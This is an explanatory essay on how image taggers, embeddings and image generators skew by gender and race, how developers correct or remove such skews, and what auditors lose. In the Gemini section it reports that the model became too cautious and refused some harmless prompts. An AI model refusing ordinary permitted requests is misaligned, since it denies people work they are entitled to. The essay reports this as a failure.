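"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups may really differ, but the decision should treat them as if they didn't, because the causes of the difference lie outside people's control. Friedler and colleagues treat this reading as mathematically the same as the first, but under it, better measurements wouldn't end the dispute. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) uses the two worldviews to argue that people who want to treat similar individuals alike and people who want equal results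 for groups disagree mainly about how much structural discrimination there is.

For image labels, the two worldviews are often compatible. Staff records show that the hospital's women and men hold different jobs, but they may still be equally able to be doctors. The figures accurately describe who works as a doctor, but they aren't reliable evidence of who could. For a label such as "attractive", accepting "what you see is what you get" means trusting the annotators.

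Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, classify fairness measures as bias-preserving or bias-transforming. HeiCAD, an AI centre at the University of Düsseldorf, explains the difference in its summary of a talk by Mittelstadt. A classifier that predicts every label in its data without error always satisfies a bias-preserving measure, but it may fail a bias-transforming one.

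A test of equal error rates is bias-preserving, because a perfect hospital tagger passes it by making no errors for either gender. A test of equal rates of the "nurse" tag is bias-transforming, because the same tagger fails it by giving the tag to 70% of women and 30% of men. As with the measures of amplification, a tagger that copied prejudiced annotators exactly would pass the test of equal error rates.

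Wachter and colleagues think EU non-discrimination law aims at equality in substance as well as in form, and they recommend bias-transforming measures to achieve it. This is a persuasive reason to question a hiring model that copies past decisions, because an employer can change whom it hires. It applies less well to a model that tags photos, because changing the tag on a photo of a nurse doesn't change her job.

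### Four uses

A tag makes a claim about one person, so the true share of women among nurses is a weak defence of a wrong label. Aiming for equal shares would be no better, because it would require 200 false tags in the hospital. Correction should aim to reduce mistakes about female doctors and male nurses by relying on badges, equipment and captions. If there is no such evidence, "hospital worker" is more accurate than a guess based on gender.

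A picture of a male nurse isn't false, because a picture that illustrates a job usually shows nobody in particular. Munton's argument gives a reason to draw male nurses sometimes. About one US nurse in eight is a man, so even someone who wants pictures to mirror the workforce should object to a generator that always draws the most likely gender. Whether to aim for equal shares depends on the purpose. Equal shares make sense in a children's book about careers, but not in a picture of a hospital ward in 1950 or a chart of today's workforce. When the request is ambiguous, a developer can offer a choice. Wang and colleagues give the example of Google translating the gender-neutral Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

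The case for keeping a skew is strongest when the goal is to estimate a population. A researcher who wants to know how many women appear in an archive needs the real number, and a tagger adjusted to give equal shares would destroy that information. The researcher should still correct for the tagger's known errors, because doing so makes the count more accurate. People who want to change society need such numbers too. As Emerick and Hildebrand point out, an argument for affirmative action starts from statistics about existing disparities.

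An auditor needs to see a model's output both with and without the correction. The corrected output shows what users receive, and the uncorrected output shows what the model has learned and how much the correction changes. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues recommend compensating for a skew, which can leave both outputs available if the developer lets auditors switch the compensation off.

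## Correcting a skew while keeping the label

Whether a developer can switch a correction off for an auditor depends on where the correction acts. A developer can correct a skew by changing the training data, the model's internal representations, the cut-off that turns a score into a label or, in an image generator, how it handles prompts. Resetting a cut-off takes seconds, but undoing a change to the training data means training another model.

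### Rebalancing the training data

Suppose the invented hospital's 1,000 staff photos, with correct labels, are a training set. Women are 70% of the nurses and 30% of the doctors, so a model can use gender as a clue to the job. The developer can remove the clue by dropping photos. Keeping 150 of the 350 female nurses, 150 of the 350 male doctors and everyone else leaves 600 photos, 150 for each combination of gender and job. The developer can also keep all the photos and change how much each one counts in training. If each female nurse and male doctor counts as 0.71 of a photo (250 ÷ 350) and everyone else as 1.67 (250 ÷ 150), each combination counts as 250 photos.

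This is harder with web data, where one picture can involve several groups and occupations. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, describe an algorithm called M4 that gives each example a weight q between 0 and 1. It looks for weights that bring two averages over the dataset close to zero:

average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

Here s is 1 if the example shows a member of a group and 0 if it doesn't, π is the share the developer wants that group to have, and y is 1 if the example involves a given occupation. The first condition sets the group's overall share, and the second removes the link between the group and the occupation. With π = 0.5, each female nurse in the hospital adds 0.5 × q to the second sum and each male nurse subtracts 0.5 × q. Without weights, the sum is 175 − 75 = 100. If female nurses get a weight of about 0.43 and male nurses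 a weight of 1, it is 75 − 75 = 0. The developer has to choose π, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave open because the right target depends on the context.

They used the weights to decide which examples to keep, which removed about 10% of the data, and trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. The general preference for the word "man" over "woman", which they measured on 8,000 ImageNet pictures, depended mostly on the data used last in training, so using balanced data for only the final 10% of training had a large effect. The link between gender and occupations instead weakened gradually the longer the model trained on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. The team therefore recommends using balanced data from the start.

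Balancing occupations by gender may not be enough if a model can still learn the link between them indirectly. A cockpit looks like a machine, for example, and machines may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. The team also tried to break the link between gender and such proxies, including "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced the general preference for "man" but made the correction for occupations less effective, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

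The largest test used SigLIP, a newer design, trained on 10 billion examples from which the team had removed pictures with badly matching captions. They showed the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which of them had a given occupation. The gap is the difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman. These are the gaps for the worst occupation in each set of test pictures:

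| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and a gap of 29.9 points means about 65%. Balancing removed between 12% and 28% of the worst gap. With balancing, accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures also rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO pictures with a correct caption among the model's top five choices rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. With less carefully filtered data, balancing had improved classification but made the models worse at matching pictures with captions, because it removed many examples that showed people.

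Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing the dataset has an effect but is not enough by itself. Their balanced dataset had little or no remaining link between gender and the listed occupations, at least according to the automatic annotations they used, but the model still had gaps of 20 to 34 points. This makes it risky to infer a dataset's makeup from a model's labels, because someone who saw only those gaps would probably infer an imbalance that the developers had already removed.

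Developers can also create an imbalance by accident while preparing data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the image generator's training data created or amplified biases towards certain demographics. The company tried to make the model no more biased than one trained on the unfiltered data, rather than to represent groups equally. For DALL·E 3, it loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and used narrower ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that this reduced a bias against generating women, whose pictures the broad filters had disproportionately affected. Counting the people in the raw collection would not have revealed this skew, because it arose during filtering.

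### Removing a gender direction

A developer who can't retrain a model may be able to edit what it has learned. In the best-known example, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found the direction in which female words differ from male ones in word embeddings and removed it from words that shouldn't have a gender.

Real embeddings use hundreds of numbers per word, but an invented one with two numbers is enough to show the calculation. Suppose that "she" is (0.3, 0.4) and "he" is (−0.3, −0.4). The gender direction g is the difference, (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. If "nurse" is w = (−0.5, 1.0), the part of it that lies along the gender direction is:

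w · g = (−0.5 × 0.6) + (1.0 × 0.8) = 0.5

Subtracting that part gives the corrected word:

w′ = w − (w · g)g = (−0.5, 1.0) − 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6)

The dot product of two word vectors measures how similar the words are, once adjusted for the vectors' lengths. "Nurse" scores 0.25 with "she" and −0.25 with "he" before the correction, and zero with both after it. Words such as "mother" keep their gender, since otherwise a model couldn't tell a mother from a father.

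To check the result, the researchers had people rate the embedding's analogies, such as "she is to midwife as he is to doctor". Ten raters called that one biased, and nine objected to the pair "nurse" and "surgeon". After the correction, neither pair was among the most criticised. The worst was "hostess" and "bartender", with eight objections, and the numbers fell quickly further down the list. A few pairs remained, including "salesperson" and "salesman", which seven raters objected to both before and after, probably because "salesman" is a male word that the method doesn't change.

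Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings mostly hide it. They tested two and found that the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected the bias, which could be recovered from them.

To see how this can happen, suppose each word has a third number, which is 0.7 for "nurse", "hairdresser" and "receptionist", words that often appear in similar contexts in web text, and −0.7 for "pilot", "mechanic" and "engineer". The gender direction has a zero in third place, so the subtraction doesn't change this number. None of the six words is now closer to "she" than to "he", but they still form the same two groups. Someone who knows that "nurse" used to lean female can guess that "hairdresser" did too, and any program that uses the embedding can infer the same.

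The correction hides the skew from one kind of audit more thoroughly than it removes it. If Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had used a corrected embedding, their comparisons of occupations with female and male words would have come out near zero for every occupation, whatever the text contained, even though words with similar original leanings would still have been grouped together. An auditor therefore needs a test that the developer didn't correct for, such as training a second program to predict each word's original leaning from its neighbours.

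Gonen and Goldberg conclude that nobody should trust these methods to make a model gender-neutral. Their evidence comes from embeddings of single words, so it doesn't prove that similar edits to today's image models fail the same way. Researchers have also tried removing such directions from CLIP, and the same test would apply to those edits.

### Separate cut-offs for women and men

The next opportunity comes after the model has scored a picture but before it returns a label. Suppose that the hospital's tagger gives each photo a score from 0 to 100 for "nurse", tags everyone who scores 50 or more as a nurse, and tags the rest as doctors. These invented scores would produce the mistakes described earlier:

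| Score for "nurse" | Female nurses | Female doctors | Male nurses | Male doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 320 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 to 69 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 30 to 49 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Below 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 330 |

A score in the fifties or sixties means different things for women and men. Two thirds of the women in that range are doctors, but all the men are nurses. The developer could therefore raise the cut-off for women to 70 and lower it for men to 30:

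| | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of "nurse" tags | 88% | 71% |
| Female doctors tagged "nurse" | 53% | 13% |
| Male doctors tagged "nurse" | 0% | 6% |
| Female nurses tagged "doctor" | 0% | 9% |
| Male nurses tagged "doctor" | 60% | 20% |
| People labelled correctly | 83% | 90% |

The women's share is now close to the true 70%, and the tagger makes fewer mistakes overall. But 30 female nurses and 20 male doctors who used to get the right tag now get the wrong one. The error rates are closer together but still unequal, and moving one cut-off per group usually can't equalise both kinds of error at once.

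Accuracy improved only because the tagger's scores were misleading. If the original cut-offs had already made the fewest possible errors, as in the calculations by Leino and colleagues, any change to them would have reduced accuracy.

The method needs correct labels for a sample of photos to set the cut-offs. It also needs the gender of the person in every new photo, which the developer would usually have to guess from appearance. A short-haired female doctor with a score of 40 gets the right tag under both the single cut-off and the women's cut-off. But if the tool used to guess gender classifies her as a man, the men's cut-off of 30 applies and the system tags her as a nurse. A correction meant to help female doctors could then harm those who look least like the women in the tool's training data. Zhao and colleagues' constraints, which adjust scores until a whole batch has the required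 shares, also depend on guessed gender.

Separate cut-offs are also better suited to a tagger with a short, fixed list of labels than to a model like CLIP, which can score a picture against any word a user types. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that the usual statistical definitions of fairness don't extend easily to such models.

An auditor who sees only the new tags can't tell that the tagger originally labeled half the female doctors as nurses. But this correction is the easiest to reverse, because if the developer supplies the scores, the auditor can apply the old cut-off of 50 and recover every original tag.

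### Steering an image generator

An image generator produces a picture instead of a score, so it has no cut-off to adjust. Its developer can add words to the user's prompt before it reaches the generator, or train the generator further to produce a wider range of people.

The effect of adding words is easy to calculate if the generator always draws the gender it is asked for, as Stable Diffusion almost always did in Seshadri and colleagues' test. Let m be women's share of the pictures without any rewriting, and x the share of prompts to which a program adds "female". Then:

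women's share of the pictures = x + (1 − x) × m

If the generator draws women in 10% of its pictures of doctors, adding "female" to 44% of the prompts raises that to 50%.

OpenAI announced a correction of its image generator DALL·E 2 on 18 July 2022 (ForkLog, *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*). In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company wrote that it applied a new technique "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. It didn't say whether the technique rewrote the prompts.

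The only result OpenAI gave was that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, so the share of users saying this could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The company also said the new images more accurately reflected the diversity of the world's population, which is a different baseline from the people who do a particular job. About half the world's population is female, but a generator that drew half its firefighters as women would match most countries' fire services less closely than one that drew a tenth as women.

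Google's correction of Gemini became much better known because it went wrong. The company launched a feature for generating pictures of people in early February 2024 and paused it about three weeks later. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in particular historical settings. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning consisted of further training, added instructions or both.

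OpenAI's rule of acting only when a prompt leaves out race and gender wouldn't by itself have prevented such pictures, because a request for a Viking mentions neither but still implies a time and place. A correction also has to account for what the prompt implies, which is much harder than checking for a list of words.

The failure was easy to notice because people know roughly what the historical figures looked like. The same tuning could change pictures of dog walkers just as much without anyone noticing, because there is no obvious right answer to compare them with.

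### What an auditor needs from the developer

Suppose an auditor finds women in half of a generator's pictures of doctors. The formula above gives this result for a model that would draw 10% women by itself, with "female" added to 44% of the prompts, and also for a model that would draw 40% women, with the word added to 17%. More pictures won't settle which is right, because there is one equation with two unknowns.

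The other corrections create the same difficulty. The output depends on both the data and the correction, and an outsider sees only their combined effect. What would separate them differs from method to method:

| Correction | What would reveal the original skew |
|---|---|
| Rebalanced training data | The data before rebalancing, or a model trained on it |
| Removed gender direction | The original embedding |
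| Separate cut-offs | The scores |
| Rewritten prompts | The generator with rewriting switched off, or a record of the added words |
| Further training | A copy of the model from before that training |

A record of the added words would be enough for the fourth row if the program chose at random which prompts to change, because the auditor could then count women in only the pictures from unchanged prompts. The first row is the most demanding because the developer may never have trained a model on the unbalanced data, and training one just for an audit could be very expensive. Access to the data is usually a more realistic request. It is also better for finding out who was in the dataset, since even an uncorrected model can exaggerate the skews in its data.

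### The US order on "woke AI"

The historical pictures also led to a political reaction against correction. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its first example is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its pictures. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of diversity, equity and inclusion, which it describes as a threat to reliable AI.

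The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving truthful answers to factual requests, putting accuracy first and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A developer can meet the disclosure condition by revealing documents such as the system prompt, which contains its standing instructions to the model.

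The word "intentionally" makes the second principle stricter about corrections than about inherited skews. An official might call a developer's deliberate choice to add "female" to prompts ideological, while a developer who leaves a model alone has arguably built in no judgement, even if it draws mostly men for a job that mostly women do. The truth-seeking principle could count against that model, but it covers requests for facts, and "a photo of a social worker" isn't clearly one. The order sets no baseline for judging whether a picture of a job is accurate.

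It also has limited force over images, although images helped prompt it. The binding rules apply to models that generate natural-language responses. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It tells agencies that buy image generators to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documentation to require.

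For every language model, agencies have to request an acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way to report bad output, and the developer's summary of the model, system or data. These summaries often describe the training process, known risks and benchmark scores. Vought notes that vendors rarely produce separate summaries for the model, the system and the data. If an agency needs more, it can ask about system prompts, filters, the steps taken during and after training, the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes a reseller made. It should avoid demanding the model's weights where possible.

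These requests could help an auditor find out that a correction exists and perhaps what it was for. They don't cover the model's output without the correction, and the answers go to the agency buying the model, so independent researchers may never see them. In the online publication Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

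Agencies have since turned the principles into contract terms, in differing ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) makes compliance with them a condition of eligibility and payment, and allows the department to end a contract over a violation. It also requires bidders to submit a plan for testing and mitigating bias, which it defines as systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes. A vendor may therefore have to correct some skews and also prove that none of its corrections is ideological.

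A contract clause from the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final text mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the output. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content".

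Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts and called the underlying requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports both reactions and adds that contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the principles. The phrase is hard to apply to a generator that draws equal numbers of female and male doctors, because nobody asked for either equal numbers or the dataset's numbers.

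The Pentagon has kept the original principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told purchasing officials in a memo dated 20 October 2026 that compliance is mandatory. He also supplied templates they can adapt to the risk of each purchase. The General Services Administration's clause still has to go through formal rulemaking, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

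## Removing labels and datasets, and what auditors lose

Developers sometimes remove a troublesome label, or the data behind it, instead of correcting it. If they block the label in a finished model's output, users stop seeing the word, but the model may keep the association it learned. Deleting a category from the training data affects only models trained afterwards. Withdrawing a whole dataset doesn't change existing models, and it can remove evidence that outsiders would need to explain them.

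### Google Photos and the word "gorilla"

In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. In 2018 it confirmed that it had also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to a WIRED report reprinted in the AI Incident Database.

The block was still there eight years after the incident. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) describes a test of several photo apps on 44 pictures. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, baboons, orangutans or monkeys. Google Lens, a separate tool that searches the web using a photo, didn't name a gorilla either. But it returned photos of other gorillas, so it evidently recognised the animal.

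Google has since added its Gemini model to Photos search, so the 2023 result may be out of date. Blocking a word still seems to leave other ways to find the same pictures. In Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), a user reports getting no results for "cannabis" or "marijuana" but finding the pictures by searching for "hemp".

Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the original mistake happened because the training data contained too few photos of Black people. Google says it has since made its image collections more diverse. Outsiders can't check whether that helped, because with the "gorilla" label blocked, no photo would get that label even if the model still confused Black people with gorillas.

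Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She told the newspaper that people rarely need to label a gorilla and that a mistake does serious harm. That is hard to dispute at Google's scale, since a model that made this mistake in one of every ten million photos of people would still make it 100 times in a billion such photos. This is a reason to hide the label from users, but Google could have done that and still published the error rate.

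Blocking also works only for mistakes that someone has already noticed. In 2020, a Google service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer "gun", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*.

### Gender labels at Google and Microsoft

In February 2020, Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in Cloud Vision, the service that had tagged the congressional portraits. A spokesperson explained that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", according to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*.

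Google's statement is too strong as a claim about averages. VentureBeat cites a University of Colorado Boulder study in which services from Amazon, Microsoft and others correctly classified more than 95% of the men and women who weren't transgender, but classified trans men as women 38% of the time. The statement does hold for any one person, since nothing in the photo shows whether that person is an exception.

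Removing the two labels does little to reduce other skews. The invented hospital's tagger never outputs a gender, yet it still labels 53% of the female doctors as nurses. In the congressional portraits, the service applied "hairstyle" mostly to women, and deleting "woman" wouldn't have changed that. Researchers can still measure such a skew if they know people's gender from another source, as they do for members of Congress, but not if they relied on the service's labels to identify women.

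Microsoft removed more labels. *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that the company's face-analysis service would stop inferring emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. These features were unavailable to new customers from 21 June 2022, and existing customers could use them until 30 June 2023. Microsoft pointed out that there is no agreed definition of emotions and that the link between expression and feeling doesn't hold across regions and groups. The Japanese raters who often saw a different emotion from the one a woman was posing illustrate the difficulty. The company also feared that customers would use the predictions to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

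Microsoft kept these capabilities for "controlled accessibility scenarios", such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The company still used the inferences to describe people to some users, but auditors could no longer send a set of faces through the public service and compare error rates, as Buolamwini and Gebru had done in 2018.

Some critics want any label on a person to require that person's consent. After Google's decision, the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock argued that all such tags should be "opt-in, consensual, and revokable", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Microsoft, IBM, and Amazon are under pressure to drop gender labels* (2020). This standard would rule out even accurate labels applied without consent, including occupations such as "nurse" as well as genders such as "woman".

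### Thinning out ImageNet's people

ImageNet's makers went further upstream, to the training categories. Yang and colleagues worked in three steps, of which the first two were about the categories themselves:

| | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Without the "unsafe" ones | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Without those that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

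In the first step, the graduate students judging the categories had instructions to err on the side of caution and flag even ordinary terms for nationality, religion, politics and gender, with examples including "woman", "Asian" and "Christian". They therefore flagged "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" as well as the slurs. The team planned to delete all 1,593 flagged categories.

In the second step, crowd workers scored the remaining categories out of five for how easy they were to picture. To catch careless raters, the researchers included 20 control questions with supposedly obvious answers, such as "nurse", for which the right answer was 5. They advised against training models on the 1,081 categories that averaged less than 4.

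People can find a word easy to picture even when a photo can't show whether it applies. "Daughter" scored 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although Yang and colleagues admit that being female is the only visible trait that should mark either. Stereotypes can make a word easy to picture, so this step may have kept some categories because of them. "Mother" passed with 4.3, and its pictures mostly showed women holding children.

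As a third step, the researchers proposed a web tool to balance who appeared in the remaining pictures. It would drop pictures of the overrepresented group until a category matched a target the user chose, such as equal numbers of women and men or the shares in a census. The tool would balance only one trait at a time, because balancing gender and skin colour together would leave too few pictures. The researchers estimated that the tool could offer an even split in 131 categories for gender, 117 for skin colour and 81 for adult age groups.

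If a category has 80 pictures of men and 20 of women, and a user asks for equal numbers, the tool keeps 90% of the smaller group (18 pictures) and matches them with 18 pictures of men. It discards the other two pictures of women to protect privacy, because keeping them would let anyone conclude that the annotators had marked every missing picture as male. With those two gone, 62 of the 64 missing pictures show men, so a guess of "male" would still be right 97% of the time, but nobody could be certain about a particular person.

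The team also withheld the labels for gender, skin colour and age that crowd workers had given to 13,900 pictures, because a wrong label could distress the person in the photo. Yang and colleagues accept that this has a drawback, since without the labels other researchers can't compare a classifier's error rates between groups on these pictures. To check whether a model recognises dark-skinned gymnasts as reliably as light-skinned ones, they have to judge everyone's skin colour again, with the same risk of mistakes.

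None of this affected the smaller competition version of ImageNet, whose three categories of people all passed both tests.

### 80 Million Tiny Images

The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the entire dataset. This collection from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University held 79.3 million pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels. Like ImageNet, it took its labels from the nouns in WordNet. An audit, *Large image datasets* (2020), drew attention to its contents. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with a racial slur for Black people, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and others carried labels such as "child molester". The dataset also included photos taken up women's skirts without their consent.

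At the end of June 2020, the creators took the collection offline, apologised, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. They said in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020) that the collection was too large, and its pictures too small, to clean reliably by hand.

The dataset's makers could have removed the slurs without looking at the pictures, by deleting categories as ImageNet's makers did. That would have been easy to justify, since a slur is never the right label for a photo. But it wouldn't have removed the abusive photos filed under ordinary nouns or resolved the complaint about consent. *Large image datasets* reports that people had consented to none of the pictures in the collection.

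Lack of consent is a reason to remove pictures of people, whatever their labels. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) argues that this is the main problem with such images and suggests keeping the category but replacing its pictures with new ones of people who consent and are paid. It also asks whether only wealthy institutions could then afford datasets, and whether most of the people in them would be poor.

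CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for testing classifiers, remained available after the collection was withdrawn. Its pictures come from the collection, but its labels were made separately.

### What disappears with a dataset

Crawford and Paglen raised the objection to this kind of removal a year earlier. In January 2019, about 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet's person categories became inaccessible, and the site displayed a notice that it was under maintenance. Later that year, Duke University took down DukeMTMC, a collection of surveillance footage of students, and Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photos of 100,000 people.

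Crawford and Paglen accept that taking the datasets offline ended the most obvious breaches of privacy. But people had already downloaded the datasets many times and used them to build working systems. ImageNet Roulette, for example, appeared eight months after ImageNet's pictures went offline and ran on a model trained on them. Without the original datasets, researchers can no longer trace a skew in a working system back to its source, so they lose what Crawford and Paglen call "an important forensic method".

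Crawford and Paglen give the example of a drone system for spotting violence in crowds. Its makers asked 25 volunteers to act out punching, stabbing, shooting, kicking and strangling, and trained the system on 2,000 images of their performances. Crawford and Paglen describe the acting as almost comic and point out that the data included no harmless actions that merely look violent. They learned this from what the makers had shown publicly, but the full dataset was never released, so nobody outside could test how the system would interpret an action such as a hug. The data behind most commercial models has never been public either.

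There is good evidence that withdrawn datasets stay in use. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, analysed nearly 1,000 papers connected with three face and person datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) summarises their findings: after the withdrawal, the data remained easy to get from file-sharing sites and as part of other datasets, and researchers used it in hundreds of papers published months later.

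Use of a withdrawn dataset may eventually fade. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that an earlier study had found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, but that only four were using it in December 2022. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the later count came from web searches for the dataset's name, which would miss private projects and any that had renamed their copy.

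Copies of a withdrawn dataset are easy to find, but withdrawal can still do more to stop people from studying the dataset than from using it. The people most likely to honour a request to delete it are researchers at universities with ethics boards, who are also the most likely to publish an audit. A company that quietly keeps its copy can use it as before.

Even critics whose audits get datasets withdrawn have doubts about withdrawal. *Multimodal datasets* calls closing a dataset after an audit "often a step backwards", because it does little to fix the underlying problems. Crawford later worked on a less drastic approach with Luccioni, Corry and colleagues. Their 2022 paper, *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, proposes a standard way to document and announce a withdrawal, so that people can at least find out that it happened and why.

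ImageNet's makers left part of such a record by publishing the identification numbers of all 1,593 unsafe categories. Anyone can look up the corresponding words in WordNet. An auditor can still establish that a slur was on the list, but needs the pictures to find out whose photos were filed under it.

### Describing photos to blind people

Deleting a label can also harm the people it describes. Katzman and colleagues point out that the obvious remedies for two types of harm, reifying groups (treating them as natural and fixed) and erasing them, contradict each other. A developer can avoid reifying groups by removing every label that names one, but avoiding erasure requires adding such labels and applying them correctly. ImageNet's makers took the first approach when they flagged "woman" and "Zen Buddhist" along with the slurs.

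Other remedies create similar conflicts. If a developer makes each label equally common for Black and white football players, the result is less stereotyped but may leave out something true about how race has affected the players' lives. A platform that wants to delete demeaning pornography first needs a classifier to find it, and the classifier can misclassify content from whole communities. When the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts by queer users.

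Katzman and colleagues think the right choice depends partly on who will use the labels. In their example, a social media platform might drop risky labels, while developers of a tool that describes photos to blind and low-vision people might decide that leaving a group out is worse than sometimes getting it wrong.

Suppose software describes a wedding photo of two grooms as "two people in suits, smiling". A sighted user loses nothing, because they can see the grooms, but a blind user may never learn that two men got married. That is a strong reason for Microsoft's decision to keep its gender inferences for Seeing AI.

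But a blind user also can't check the description. If the software calls one of the grooms a woman, a sighted user will probably notice, while a blind user may repeat the mistake to the man himself. Users can be satisfied with labels that harm the people in the photos, so their satisfaction doesn't prove that the labeling is fair. Costanza-Chock's rule suggests that friends could supply their own descriptions for photos, but this doesn't help with a newspaper photo of strangers. For those, software can use the caption, or say that someone "appears to be" a man, which gives the user the information and marks it as a guess.

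### Finding unfairness without data on groups

Companies face a similar problem when they audit themselves. Microsoft, for example, offered customers software to measure whether its face-verification tools work equally well for different groups in the customers' own data. To use it, customers have to know which group each person belongs to.

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or in related jobs. Many lacked the demographic data they felt they needed to detect bias, and nearly all available methods depend on it. Some had no access to personal data at all, while others worked in fields where the law required them to collect demographic data and check for discrimination. Interviewees also raised doubts about how to define the groups, how to get meaningful consent, and whether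 a private company should guess anyone's race or gender.

Deleting such data can therefore protect a company as well as the public. If the hospital kept no record of its doctors' gender, it would know only that its tagger was wrong about 17% of staff. Neither the hospital nor anyone who sued it could find out that all the doctors the tagger had labelled as nurses were women.

### Keeping the evidence under restrictions

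One compromise is to restrict who can see the data. The researchers who labelled 200 million people in LAION-400M did this with their annotations. If ImageNet's makers had done the same with their withheld labels, approved researchers could have measured error rates by skin colour without anyone posting a stranger's supposed gender online. *Multimodal datasets* favoured a stricter licence for LAION-400M itself, to limit its use outside research. Crawford and Paglen also call for ways to give researchers access without perpetuating the harm.

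Restricting access to a dataset doesn't mean the people in the photos have consented. It also lets whoever controls access turn away a hostile auditor. A university archive would be a more credible choice to control access than the company whose model is being audited.

Another compromise is to build a test set from people who agree to take part. Sony AI released one in 2025, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), with 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants were paid and can withdraw later. They also reported their own pronouns and ancestry, so auditors don't have to guess anyone's gender from their appearance. In Sony's tests, some models were less accurate for people who use "she", and the researchers traced this to the greater variety of their hairstyles.

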